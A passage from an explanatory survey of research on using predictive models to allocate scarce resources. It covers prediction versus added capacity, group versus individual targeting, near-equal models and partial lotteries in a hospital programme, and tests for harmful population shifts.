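Many employment offices want to find the people in greatest need rather than those who would gain most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts the ratio to this goal. It measures utility as the share of the worst-off group that gets a place, and accuracy as the R² of the predicted outcome.

In their model, prediction is a "first and last-mile effort". When a predictor explains almost nothing, a small improvement helps a lot, because the utility depends on the square root of R². Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 increases γ by as much as raising it from 0.16 to 0.25. Better prediction is also valuable when the predictor is nearly perfect and there are exactly as many places as people in the target group. In between, adding capacity usually helps more. If R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and there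 are no more places than people in the target group, adding one percentage point of capacity increases the number of them found by at least as much as adding one point of R².

The researchers then tested this on German jobseekers, using a model with an R² of 0.15. They defined the target group as the 15% who would be out of work longest. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the model found 28% of this group, and with places for 25% it found 56%. Finding three quarters of the group would require places for about 40% of jobseekers. As in the theory, adding capacity did more good than improving the model when places were scarce.

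They also compared the model with a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. The tree's R² was 5% lower, and it found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people in the target group, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference by adding places, so it can compare the cost of those places with the cost of running the more complex model.

### Interviews or more places

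Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues built on this work in a 2026 paper that introduces a software toolkit for making such comparisons with a programme's own data. In their jobseeker example from the first section, 100 places reached 15 people in the target group when assigned by lottery, 42 when assigned with the model and 100 with perfect prediction. Better prediction could therefore reach at most 58 more of them, but an office also needs to know what a realistic improvement would be worth.

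The researchers considered jobseekers over 35 whose records lack information about their last job, who make up about 3% of cases. Caseworkers could interview them for an hour each to fill the gap, or the office could use the same time to add places, at four hours per place. For every 1,000 jobseekers, it could hold 30 interviews or add between seven and eight places.

With places for 15% of jobseekers, the interviews would do as much good as the extra places only if they reduced the model's root-mean-square error for this group by 20%. A 17% reduction would already make the predictions as accurate as they are for the average jobseeker, so the interviews would have to make a hard-to-predict group easier to predict than average. If the model explained 15% of the variation in this group, it would have to explain 46% to reduce the error by 20%.

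Interviewing only the people near the cut-off is much more promising, because a small change in their scores can decide whether they get a place. The break-even reduction then falls below 5%. A 10% reduction would be worth about 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time, or 250 places, which is about 2% of the 13,000 places available for the 86,692 jobseekers in the test data.

All these figures rest on a simulated improvement. The researchers did not interview anyone. They moved each prediction p part of the way towards the true outcome w:

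new prediction = p + η(w − p).

If η is 0.1, a jobseeker with a predicted 300 days of unemployment who was actually out of work for 500 gets a new prediction of 320 days. Every prediction improves in this way, even when the error came from events that no interview could have revealed. Real data would improve some predictions and make others worse.

The simulation probably overstates somewhat the benefit of a given reduction in error. With normally distributed outcomes and an initial R² of 0.15, a simulated 10% reduction ranks people as well as a real model with an R² of 0.35, but a real, well-calibrated model with the same error would have an R² of only 0.31. A bigger problem is that the calculation shows how much the interviews would have to improve the predictions, but not how much they would.

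Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo checked a similar assumption by training models on different amounts of data. As the models improved, their errors shrank, but the distribution of the errors stayed much the same. However, the simulation only partly reproduced the difference between the simple tree and the complex model, because the complex model was especially good at distinguishing the longer periods of unemployment.

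A revised version of the toolkit paper avoids the assumption by adding five groups of real information, such as demographic details and employment history. Most of the benefit came from one group, the jobseeker's past dealings with the employment agency. If each group cost as much as five percentage points of capacity, the office should buy the most useful information before spending on places.

### When a wrong allocation does harm

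These comparisons assume that giving a place to someone outside the target group does no harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that the conclusion can reverse if such a place does harm, for example when a compulsory course keeps people from looking for work.

The German results help to explain why. Going from 100 to 250 places per 1,000 jobseekers raises the number of people reached in the target group from 42 to 84, so only 28% of the extra places go to someone in that group. If a wrong allocation does h times as much harm as a correct one does good, as in the net benefit calculation, an extra place is worth 0.28 − 0.72h on average. Better prediction can instead replace a wrong allocation with a correct one, which is worth 1 + h.

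Correcting one choice is worth between three and four extra places if h is 0, and about 12 if h is 0.25, because the value of an extra place has then fallen to 0.10 and that of a correction has risen to 1.25. Once h exceeds 0.39, extra places do more harm than good, so only better prediction is worth investing in.

### Cash transfers in Ethiopia

The revised toolkit paper also studies a hypothetical cash-transfer programme, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Such programmes often use a short questionnaire about a household's members, home and possessions to predict how poor it is. In the simulation, a questionnaire costs $13 and a transfer costs $100 a year, both adjusted for local prices. The simulation treats households that have not answered the questionnaire as average.

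A planner can therefore spend money on surveying more households or on paying more of them. Suppose the programme can pay 5% of households. If it surveys 20%, it can choose the poorest-looking quarter of those surveyed, and if it surveys 40%, it can choose the poorest-looking eighth.

When the goal was to reach as many households as possible below the poverty line of $3 a day, paying one more household did much more good than surveying one more, but cost nearly eight times as much. With 20% of households surveyed and 5% paid, an extra dollar did the same good either way, so the programme could not gain by moving money from one to the other. As the budget grew, the best plan was to expand both together.

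The result changed when the researchers used a utility function that values a transfer more the poorer the household is. Under this function, a small transfer is worth about eight times as much to a household with half the consumption of another. Finding the very poorest then became valuable enough to justify spending much of the initial budget on surveys. Two planners with the same data, model and costs could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they valued helping the very poorest differently.

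The size of the transfer matters too. When 20% of households were surveyed, a small budget did the most good when spent on large payments to a few households, while a larger budget did the most good when spread over smaller payments to many. The researchers varied how many households had real survey data, so this case, unlike the interview example, doesn't depend on moving predictions towards the truth.

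### Targeting individuals or whole groups

Instead of predicting individual need, an organisation might also direct help to the neediest schools or neighbourhoods. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model. Each person's welfare is between 0 and 1, and treatment raises it by a fixed amount, up to the maximum of 1. Targeting individuals requires paying for predictions first. Targeting groups uses group averages, which are free, and local staff can mostly avoid treating the best-off people in each group.

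Suppose predictions cost 20% of a budget that could otherwise pay for 1,000 treatments. Individual targeting can treat 800 people, all of whom get the full benefit. Group targeting can treat 1,000, so it does at least as well if no more than 200 treatments go to people who are already too well off to benefit. That is likely when people in need are concentrated in a few groups, or when the budget is small, so only the neediest groups receive help. If predictions have a fixed price, they also take up a larger share of a small budget.

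Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with household incomes in American school districts. They assume that predictions cost 20% of the budget and that staff can leave out the best-off 30% of students in each district. Group targeting did better in districts around Los Angeles and in New York State, while individual targeting did better in Utah. Inequality between districts in New York was almost twice that in Los Angeles and four times that in Utah.

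The fixed treatment effect favours group targeting, because finding the neediest person brings no more benefit than finding anyone else with room to improve. Shirali and colleagues obtain similar results when the effect declines slowly as welfare rises. If the effect declined steeply, individual predictions would be more useful.

*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that delaying an allocation to collect more data for better predictions can reduce total welfare when inequality or the budget is high.

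In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) question two of Shirali and colleagues' assumptions: that delivering help takes the same resources everywhere, and that local staff know whom to leave out. They study outreach workers who go door to door telling tenants at risk of eviction about available help. Visiting another home in the same neighbourhood takes fewer resources than travelling to a new neighbourhood. Under group targeting, the workers visit every home in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk properties, while under individual targeting they visit only the high-risk properties.

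The researchers fitted their model to court records of evictions in St. Louis, which is highly segregated racially and economically. Individual targeting still reached considerably more high-risk properties on the same budget, because those properties were spread over many neighbourhoods. Workers who knocked on every door would spend much of their time at homes with little risk.

In an earlier simulation of eviction outreach, *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) estimated that risk scores would let caseworkers reach 8.5% more eviction-prone properties in the same time than neighbourhood-based outreach, and 28% more than visiting buildings with recent evictions. Improvements in outreach corresponded much more closely to improvements in AUC than to improvements in the area under the precision-recall curve, which some researchers prefer for rare outcomes. AUC, a standard validation measure, was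 therefore a useful guide in this simulation to which model would reach more people.

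## Whether equally scored models help as many people, and the same people

An organisation that has decided how many places to pay for may still have to choose between models with the same validation performance. The choice could change how many qualified people get a place, or only which of them do. Jain and colleagues examined both possibilities with the data released from the hospital's care programme. Models with nearly equal validation losses selected nearly the same number of qualified patients, and mostly the same patients, although a huge number of other selections would have done equally well.

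### Near-equal models and near-equal allocations

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon set after a film by Akira Kurosawa in which four accounts of a murder conflict. The set contains every model h of a given type for which

loss(h) ≤ loss(best model) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. If the best model has a log loss of 0.28 and the tolerance is 0.01, a model with a loss of 0.289 belongs to the set and one with 0.295 does not.

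Equal-utility allocations are selections of k people that include the same number of qualified people. A model in the Rashomon set doesn't necessarily produce one, because its loss is an average over everyone in past records, while utility depends only on the people it selects from a new group. In the earlier example of ten applicants, models A and B could have equal log losses and still select different numbers of qualified people. A model outside the set can produce an equal-utility allocation if it ranks people well, even though its probabilities are inaccurate.

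Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. Any other selection with the same utility must combine four of the six qualified people with one of the four others, so the number of such selections is

C(6,4) × C(4,1) = 15 × 4 = 60,

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. That is almost a quarter of the 252 ways to fill the five places. The number grows very quickly. With 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and 25 places, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to select exactly 21 qualified people.

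### A thousand models for one hospital

Jain and colleagues ran 250 simulations in which a hospital chose among 1,000 patients, using ten random splits of the data and 25 draws of patients from each. They produced models in four ways: building simple scoring systems from different sets of features, training neural networks on random resamples of the training records, saving a network after each pass through reshuffled records, and altering a trained network's weights to raise particular patients' scores. They kept every model whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best for its method.

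With 250 places and 320 qualified patients per 1,000, the averages were:

| What varied | Validation loss | Precision | Different allocations | Agreement between two allocations | Qualified patients whom no model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.279 | 87.3% | 502 | 95% | 10.3% |
| Training records | 0.284 | 87.7% | 997 | 97% | 16.3% |
| Order of records | 0.284 | 87.7% | 75 | 99% | 28.5% |
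| Network weights | 0.290 | 87.7% | 54 | 99% | 26.5% |

The gap in precision amounts to one qualified patient in 250 places, and the method with the best validation loss had the lowest precision. Across all nine combinations of capacity and qualification rate, the largest gap between methods was 1.2 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than the limit derived earlier, √(αd). Under that limit, a model whose log loss is 0.01 above the lowest attainable could lose up to 50 qualified patients per 1,000 at this capacity. But the published figures are averages for each method, so they do not show the gap between the best and worst model in a simulation.

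When there are few validation records, models that count as nearly tied can differ by more than this. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares medical models with no statistically detectable difference in performance. Their measured accuracy still differed by up to 16%, and their validation results poorly predicted their test results. A hospital that picks the top scorer from such a group is choosing almost at random and has too little data to tell whether the choice matters.

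### How many places change hands

The agreement figures look high partly because most patients get no place from any model. Even two random draws of 250 patients from 1,000 would agree on about 62.5% of the patients. Counting places is more informative. If two allocations agree on 95% of 1,000 patients, they differ on 50, so 25 of the 250 places go to different people. At 99% agreement, only five places go to different people.

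By comparison, two allocations drawn at random from all those with the same utility agreed on 80% of patients, so 100 places went to different people. Jain and colleagues report about 75% agreement, roughly the average over their four main settings. Across all nine settings, agreement ranged from 60% to 88%.

Different models therefore gave the hospital some choice about whom to help, but far less than the number of equal-utility allocations suggests. This matters if several hospitals use different models so that they don't all turn away the same patients. A typical allocation left out about 32% of qualified patients. When only the order of the records varied, every model left out the same 28.5%, which is almost everyone a typical model left out. Varying the features reduced the share left out by every model to 10.3%. But that share excludes anyone whom even one of the 502 allocations included,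 so a qualified patient who applies to three hospitals could have a higher chance than that of being turned away by all three.

### Top-k ambiguity

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measure how much the choice of model affects who is selected in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*. *Top-k ambiguity* is the share of the best model's k selections that at least one other model in the Rashomon set would leave out. Another version counts everyone, selected or not, whose decision some model in the set would reverse. They call these people *flippable*, and they call people *stable* if every model gives them the same decision.

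For linear models, the researchers can calculate this without training many alternatives. For each selected person, an optimisation program searches the whole Rashomon set for the model that ranks that person lowest. For each person not selected, it searches for the model that ranks them highest. The program can skip most people because a simple formula proves they are too far from the cut-off to cross it.

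On part of the same hospital data, ambiguity levelled off at just over 1% for models that predicted chronic illnesses and just over 2% for those that predicted total cost. When the researchers combined predictions of illness, total cost and avoidable cost, nearly 5% of patients could gain or lose a place depending on the weight given to each. By the paper's formulas, the first two figures are shares of the places and the third is a share of all patients, so the difference is probably larger than it looks. The choice of what to predict, which had produced the racial gap in the original programme, mattered more than the choice among near-optimal models. Even so, with places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their place whatever the weights.

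These low figures seem to conflict with the simulations of Jain and colleagues, where 80% of qualified patients got a place under some scoring systems but not others. One reason for the difference is that Watson-Daniels and colleagues kept the features fixed, while the scoring systems in the simulations used different features.

Ambiguity is also a worst-case measure. Suppose a programme has 100 places and there are 100 alternative models, each of which replaces a different one of the best model's selections with the person ranked 101st. Each person the best model selects is dropped by one of the alternatives, so ambiguity is 100%, yet any two alternatives share 99 of their 100 selections. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of reoffending. There may be many near-optimal models, but if their predictions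 mostly overlap, the problem can be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests.

### Racial disparity and the benefit of hindsight

Choosing a fairer model from the Rashomon set is attractive because it would reduce a disparity without lowering validation performance. To test this idea, Jain and colleagues divided the average number of active chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected White patients. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected.

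With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, the lowest ratios the methods found were between 1.12 and 1.19. For comparison, the researchers constructed an allocation with the same utility and a ratio of 0.86 by taking the sickest patients first and alternating between Black and White patients to break ties. Among equally sick patients, all the near-optimal models gave Black patients lower scores on average, so switching from one to another would not remove that bias. The bias was present even though the models predicted illness instead of cost and did not use race as a feature.

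The contrast was weaker in other settings. With 500 places for 320 qualified patients, even the constructed allocation had a ratio of 1.21, because almost all qualified patients got a place. With 100 places, the scoring systems with different features reached ratios between 0.90 and 0.97. Those are the lowest of several hundred ratios, each based on few Black patients, so chance probably explains part of the result.

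A more basic difficulty is that both the constructed allocation and the full set of equal-utility allocations depend on knowing which illnesses patients went on to have. In the example of ten people, an office could list the 60 selections with four qualified people only if it knew who was qualified, and it could then give all five places to qualified people instead.

Some qualified patients also look the same as unqualified ones in the records. If 100 patients have the same features and five of them will be qualified, no model can tell which five. Giving the whole group a fair chance of a place would mean that most of the places it received went to unqualified patients. When every model leaves out a qualified patient, the cause may therefore be biased data or the patient's unpredictability. The comparison with all equal-utility allocations cannot distinguish these causes. A fairer standard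 would be the set of allocations with nearly the same *expected* utility, given what the hospital knew at the time.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may be unable to find all these allocations with the information they have, but argue that knowing they exist should encourage organisations to collect better information. That is a reasonable case for better data, but it doesn't show that the hospital could have made a different selection without any loss.

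### Lotteries near the cut-off

One way to vary the selection without finding new models is a *partial lottery*, which guarantees places to the people with the highest scores and draws lots for the rest. Jain and colleagues simulated two versions. The smaller one drew lots for a quarter of the places. With 250 places, about 188 went to the top-ranked patients and 62 to winners of a draw among the next 125, with better odds for higher scores. The larger one drew lots for half of the places among the next 250 patients. The last three columns show precision:

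| Places per 1,000 | Qualified per 1,000 | No lottery | Smaller lottery | Larger lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 320 | 87.6% | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| 250 | 550 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| 500 | 320 | 60.4% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| 500 | 550 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 85.0% |

The researchers put the loss from the smaller lottery at around 1%. That estimate is reasonable for the first three rows, but in the last row the loss is about two percentage points, or nine or ten qualified patients. The loss from the larger lottery is up to five points.

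The lottery loses more qualified patients when the chance of being qualified falls more steeply around the cut-off. Suppose 70% of the 62 patients just above the cut-off are qualified, and 64% of those just below it. If the lottery drew evenly from the two groups, 67% of the people it selected would be qualified on average, so the programme would select about two fewer qualified patients. If the two groups were equally likely to be qualified, the lottery would not reduce the expected number of qualified patients.

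The benefits were also modest. In the first setting, agreement between two allocations fell to 94%, compared with 95% to 99% for the four methods. According to the paper, the lottery beat all four on every fairness measure. But in the second setting, the scoring systems with different features had lower agreement and a lower racial ratio.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) gives a moral argument for lotteries, based on the work of the philosopher John Broome. He holds that people can have a *claim* to a good, for example because they need or deserve it. People with stronger claims should get a better chance, but those with weaker claims should still get some chance. If one patient has a 0.51 probability of surviving a kidney transplant and another has a 0.49 probability, always choosing the first gives the second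 no chance, despite an almost equal claim.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could also give the good to somebody with a far weaker claim. If the good were a kidney, for example, a patient with a 1% chance of survival might win it over one with a 99% chance. A partial lottery avoids this by leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. But people who care only about total benefit may see no reason to give up even a little of it to give more people a chance.

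Another argument is that if three programmes rank people in the same way, someone just below the cut-off is rejected by all three. If each programme instead gives that person an independent even chance, the risk of being rejected by all three is one in eight. In one simulation by Jain, Creel and Wilson with more than two decision-makers, a lottery that reduced expected utility by 2% led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

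Another test of lotteries used the records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, 44% of whom remained out of work for at least a year. With places for a quarter of them, three types of model had an average precision of 63.3%. Drawing lots for half of the places lowered precision by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for the same kind of lottery in the hospital simulation with 250 places and 320 qualified patients. This is probably because the Swiss models were worse at separating people on either side of the cut-off, and a lottery lowers precision least when the ranking carries little information.

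Disagreement between models can also determine who enters the lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models on resampled records and guaranteed a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top k. People whom only some of the models ranked there entered a lottery, with odds that depended on how many models did. With random forests, the lottery allocated 32% of the places among 15% of the people. Precision fell by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off.

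A lottery still leaves some arbitrary differences. In the smaller hospital lottery, the patient ranked 188th has a guaranteed place, the 189th must enter the draw, and the 314th has no chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) examines this problem in peer review at two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under existing lottery designs, a one-point change in a single review could move an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance rises gradually with the score.

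Such lotteries have attracted the most interest in research funding. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites surveys in which most scientists with doctorates supported some randomisation in awarding grants. Health care has seldom used lotteries, although *Lottery or Triage?* notes that an expert panel recommended random allocation among COVID-19 patients with similar prognoses.

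*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Pennsylvania health system used a lottery to allocate 450 courses of a preventive COVID-19 drug among 10,834 patients with severely weakened immune systems. Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries and everyone else got one. Patients from those neighbourhoods received 29.1% of the allocations, compared with 16.6% in simulated lotteries with equal odds. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, mostly because the others declined it or did not answer the phone. Black patients made up 41 of the 450 winners but only three of the 125 recipients.

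### Without a change of population

Jain and colleagues say that differences between training and test data are one reason the Rashomon set may not yield the allocations people hope for. Their experiment could not test how much a change of population matters, because all the patients came from one hospital. In the seed experiments, networks with equal scores differed on images from another camera, so models with near-equal precision at one hospital may not have it at others.

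Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that near-optimal models remain near-optimal under a small enough covariate shift. The theorem applies to losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong classifications. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two populations differ, is at most ε²/8. Then a model whose loss is within ε/2 of the best in the old population is within ε of the best in the new one.

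That is a very small shift. With ε = 0.01, the divergence can be at most 0.0000125. If respiratory patients make up 10% of an emergency department's cases and nothing else changes, their share could rise only to about 10.15% before the guarantee ends. The models might still do well after a larger change, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also does not cover precision at k or log loss, which has no upper limit.

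### An experiment that could settle the question

The closest real experiment so far was in admissions at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on overlapping sets of past applications to predict who would be admitted. The models' AUCs were 0.869 and 0.878 on one set of held-out applications. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants, produced by one of the two models, randomly selected for each applicant. The two models' scores differed for 73% of applicants.

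Showing the higher of two differing scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on decisions, but the interval allows for a relative increase of about a quarter, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The university used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, never as a cut-off. Under a top-k rule, some of the same disagreements would have decided who was admitted. The experiment did not measure whether either model led to better admissions.

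A study of allocation could borrow the random assignment and add outcomes. When two models fill the same number of places, their difference in precision is

(qualified people whom only A selects − qualified people whom only B selects) ÷ k.

People selected by both models or by neither don't affect the difference between the models. A hospital could therefore give a place to each patient who is on both lists and draw lots for the remaining places among patients on only one list. There would be twice as many of these patients as remaining places, so each would have a 50% chance. Following up everyone in the draw would show which model's additional choices were more often qualified, and comparing those who got places with those who didn't would show whether that model's additional choices also benefited more from the programme.

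Suppose the lists differ in 25 of 250 places, and 60% of the patients only on A's list are qualified, compared with 50% of those only on B's. Choosing A would then reach 2.5 more qualified patients per 250 places. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 385 patients unique to each list, or 15 to 16 rounds of 1,000 candidates. This assumes the programme does not change who counts as qualified. Comparing how much the two groups benefit would take roughly four times as many patients. To test the effect of a new population, the researchers would have to fix the models in advance and repeat the experiment at hospitals that supplied none of the training or validation data.

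## Which population changes damage an allocation

Repeating an experiment at several hospitals is slow and expensive, so developers often try to predict which population changes would make a model fail. They usually look for the change that would most increase the model's average prediction error, as in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020). Ren and colleagues argue that this method can identify the wrong change when the model allocates a scarce resource.

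Their example is an emergency department with too little of some intensive treatment. Some patients have very unpredictable outcomes but almost never need the treatment. The model predicts other patients' outcomes better, but their need for the treatment varies a lot. Prediction error would be highest if the department filled with the unpredictable patients, but hardly anyone would need the treatment, so almost any allocation would be fine. If it filled with the other patients, the error would be lower, but small mistakes could send the treatment to the wrong people.

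The same can happen under the top-k rule. Suppose 40 people compete for ten places, and a model labels everyone with a score above 0.5 as qualified. The table shows two populations it might meet:

| Qualified people | Unqualified people | Accuracy | Qualified people who get a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with a score of 0.4 | 20 with a score of 0.1 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 with a score of 0.8 | 10 with a score of 0.9, 20 with a score of 0.1 | 75% | 0 |

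A developer who looked only at accuracy would worry about the population in the top row, where the allocation is perfect.

### Patients who arrive together

Ren and colleagues measure damage by decision loss, the utility lost to wrong predictions. They calculate it for a whole round of allocation, such as one day in an emergency department, so two populations with exactly the same patients can have different decision losses. Suppose a department has 20 patients and five places a day. Half of its respiratory patients and half of its injured patients are qualified. The model identifies the qualified injured patients perfectly but cannot distinguish between respiratory patients. If ten of each arrive every day, the five places go to the five qualified injured patients, and the decision loss is zero.

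Now suppose that all 20 patients have respiratory illnesses on half of the days and injuries on the other half. On a respiratory day, the model does no better than a lottery, so on average only 2.5 of the five places go to qualified patients. Averaged over all days, the loss is 1.25 places a day. The model's accuracy, log loss and AUC over the whole year are the same in both cases, because the patients are the same. A method that treats patients as independent draws from one large pool cannot detect the difference.

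Ren and colleagues therefore use a model with two levels. At the first level, conditions such as how much flu is going around vary randomly from day to day. At the second, patients arrive independently of one another, given that day's conditions. The population can shift because some kinds of day become more common, or because the mix of patients on a given kind of day changes. The researchers only need past records that show which people belonged to the same group, and don't have to measure the conditions.

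A shift then consists of new weights for the groups and for the people within each group. The worst shift is the set of weights that maximises the average decision loss without exceeding two limits, one on each kind of change. Ren and colleagues measure the size of a change by a standard distance such as the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of

(new share − old share)² ÷ old share.

If respiratory patients go from 10% to 40% of cases and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.3²/0.1 + 0.3²/0.9 = 1.

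The method changes each record's weight but not its outcome, so it also covers conditional shift. For example, giving more weight to heart failure patients who stayed out of hospital and less to those who were admitted has the same effect on the data as a new drug that prevents admissions.

### How the search works

Once the worst loss within each group is known, finding the worst weights for the groups is fairly easy. Finding the worst weights for the people within a group is hard because their effects depend on one another. For example, an extra unqualified person with a high score does harm only by pushing a qualified person out of the top k. With 40 people in each round, there are far too many combinations to check.

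Ren and colleagues make the search manageable by rewriting the problem so that it has diminishing returns, meaning that the more weight some people have already gained, the less it adds to give weight to others. They subtract a constant from the loss so that it is never positive, and measure each person's weight as a change from its original value. They then prove that all the second derivatives are zero or negative, which makes the problem *DR-submodular*. Such problems are still hard to solve exactly, but efficient methods can find good approximate solutions.

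Ren and colleagues search for the permitted population with the highest average loss using a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It starts from the original population and simulates many rounds of allocation. It uses the losses in these rounds to estimate, for each person, how much the average loss would rise if that person had slightly more weight. It then moves the weights part of the way towards the permitted population that is worst according to these estimates, and repeats. Each search ran for 15 steps, with 35,000 simulated rounds per step.

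In theory, an algorithm of this kind might find only about 37% of the largest possible loss. But in 87% of tests on rounds of eight people, which are small enough for a standard solver, it found more than 80% of the loss the solver found. It found more than 60% in all of these tests. A planner should still treat the loss it finds as a lower estimate of the worst case.

### Fifty states and three prediction tasks

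The experiments used American census data, with each state as a group. The models predicted whether people had a job, whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, or how much they earned. A hypothetical planner then used the predictions to help people who were likely to be unemployed or poor. Ren and colleagues considered four objectives:

- *Top-k*: give the k places to as many people in the target group as possible.
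- *Knapsack*: do the same with a fixed budget, where helping someone costs more the more years of education they have.
- *Fairness*: find the target group's members equally often in every racial group.
- *Welfare*: divide a sum of money when an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. This applied only to predictions of income in dollars.

For each state and task, the researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and one with decision-focused learning, using the knapsack problem as the decision. For each model, they searched for the worst shift under each objective and under ordinary measures of prediction error. They then scored every shift on every applicable measure.

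The most striking result came from ordinary models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The shift that was worst for accuracy caused only 14% as much top-k loss as the shift that was worst for top-k. If a programme would lose five places per round in the worst case, a planner who relied on the accuracy test would expect it to lose only 0.7.

With or without decision-focused training, each shift generally did the most damage on the measure that the researchers had used to find it. Some of this is inevitable, because a successful search for the highest top-k loss should find a higher one than a search for something else. The size of the gap is more informative, but Ren and colleagues give the 14% as an example, not as a typical value. They also found that the worst shift could change when the planner's problem changed only slightly, for instance from equal costs to costs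 that depend on education. A planner therefore needs to run the search on the allocation rule they will actually use.

The income predictions show why the shifts differ. The search based on squared error gave the most weight to people with the largest errors. Some of them had high actual and predicted incomes, so they would never have received money anyway. The search based on welfare combined poor people with richer people whom the model wrongly predicted to be poor, a mixture that causes money to go to the richer people instead of the poor.

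All of these shifts came from reweighting existing records. The experiments show that a test based on accuracy can miss a damaging shift, but they don't show how often such shifts happen.

### When is it worth changing the decision?

Staff using a model need to know when a change in the population calls for action. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful only if it increases the model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, by more than a chosen tolerance. They point out that populations change all the time, so a test that detects any change would raise many needless alarms.

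One test for harmful population changes calculates an upper limit for a model's loss on validation data and a lower limit for its loss in use. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. Staff can check the test after every new case and still keep the chance of ever getting a false alarm below, say, 5%. The test needs true outcomes for at least some new cases. It defines harm as a drop in predictive performance, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

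Podkopaev and Ramdas allow any loss with a fixed upper limit, so a hospital could in principle use each day's decision loss instead of prediction error. But the hospital still couldn't tell from a higher loss whether it could reduce that loss. On the respiratory days in the earlier example, 2.5 places a day go to unqualified patients, and no model with the same features could prevent that, so retraining the model would waste money.

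Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, test for the *optimality gap*, which is the loss from the current decision minus the loss from the best available decision under the new conditions. This gap can grow even if the current decision does no worse than before, because a better one may have become possible.

In one of their experiments, a planner divides shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories before knowing the demand. Pictures of products represent the demand. A harmless shift changes the types of clothing but not the shares of the three categories. A harmful shift changes the shares so that another division would be better, while the cost of the current one hardly changes. The table shows how often three tests raised an alarm in 50 trials with a large shift:

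| What the test detects | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the pictures | 100% | 66% |
| A higher loss from the current decision | 6% | 4% |
| An optimality gap | 6% | 68% |

Zheng and colleagues designed the harmful shift so that a test for higher loss would miss it. The table therefore shows that the tests can disagree, but not how often they would in practice. Their own test also missed the harmful shift in about a third of the trials.

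Zheng and colleagues also applied their test for an optimality gap to records from the Atlanta police, who had divided the city into six patrol zones in 2011. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm at every check, while the test for an optimality gap raised its first in June 2016. The department replaced the zones in March 2019, and the new ones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%. To calculate the gap, the researchers had to assume that the planners wanted to balance response times and workload across zones, and infer from the old zones how much weight the planners gave to each. If that assumption is wrong, the gap may not correspond to any real loss. The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that a decision is still good, since there may be too little data to tell.

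Liu and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, consider decisions that an organisation makes separately for each person and does not revise. They calculate the smallest loss consistent with the old and new populations, without knowing how any individual has changed. This minimum is zero if each decision would suit the same share of people as before, even if the populations differ in other ways.

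A hospital has good reason to review its decisions if the minimum loss is above zero, but a minimum of zero doesn't show that those decisions are still right. If 10% of patients needed close monitoring last year and 10% need it this year, the minimum is zero even if last year's 10% have all recovered and other patients have fallen ill. Liu and Liu got closer to the true loss for patients with Parkinson's disease by accounting for the number of patients whose best decision had stayed the same.

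### How small a shift is enough

To search for the worst shift, a planner must first decide how large a shift to allow. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem around. The planner chooses the highest acceptable loss, y, and they calculate the smallest shift that would reach it:

stability = the smallest KL(Q‖P) over all populations Q whose average loss is at least y.

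Here P is the original population and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of new share × ln(new share ÷ old share). Higher stability means the population has to change more before performance becomes unacceptable.

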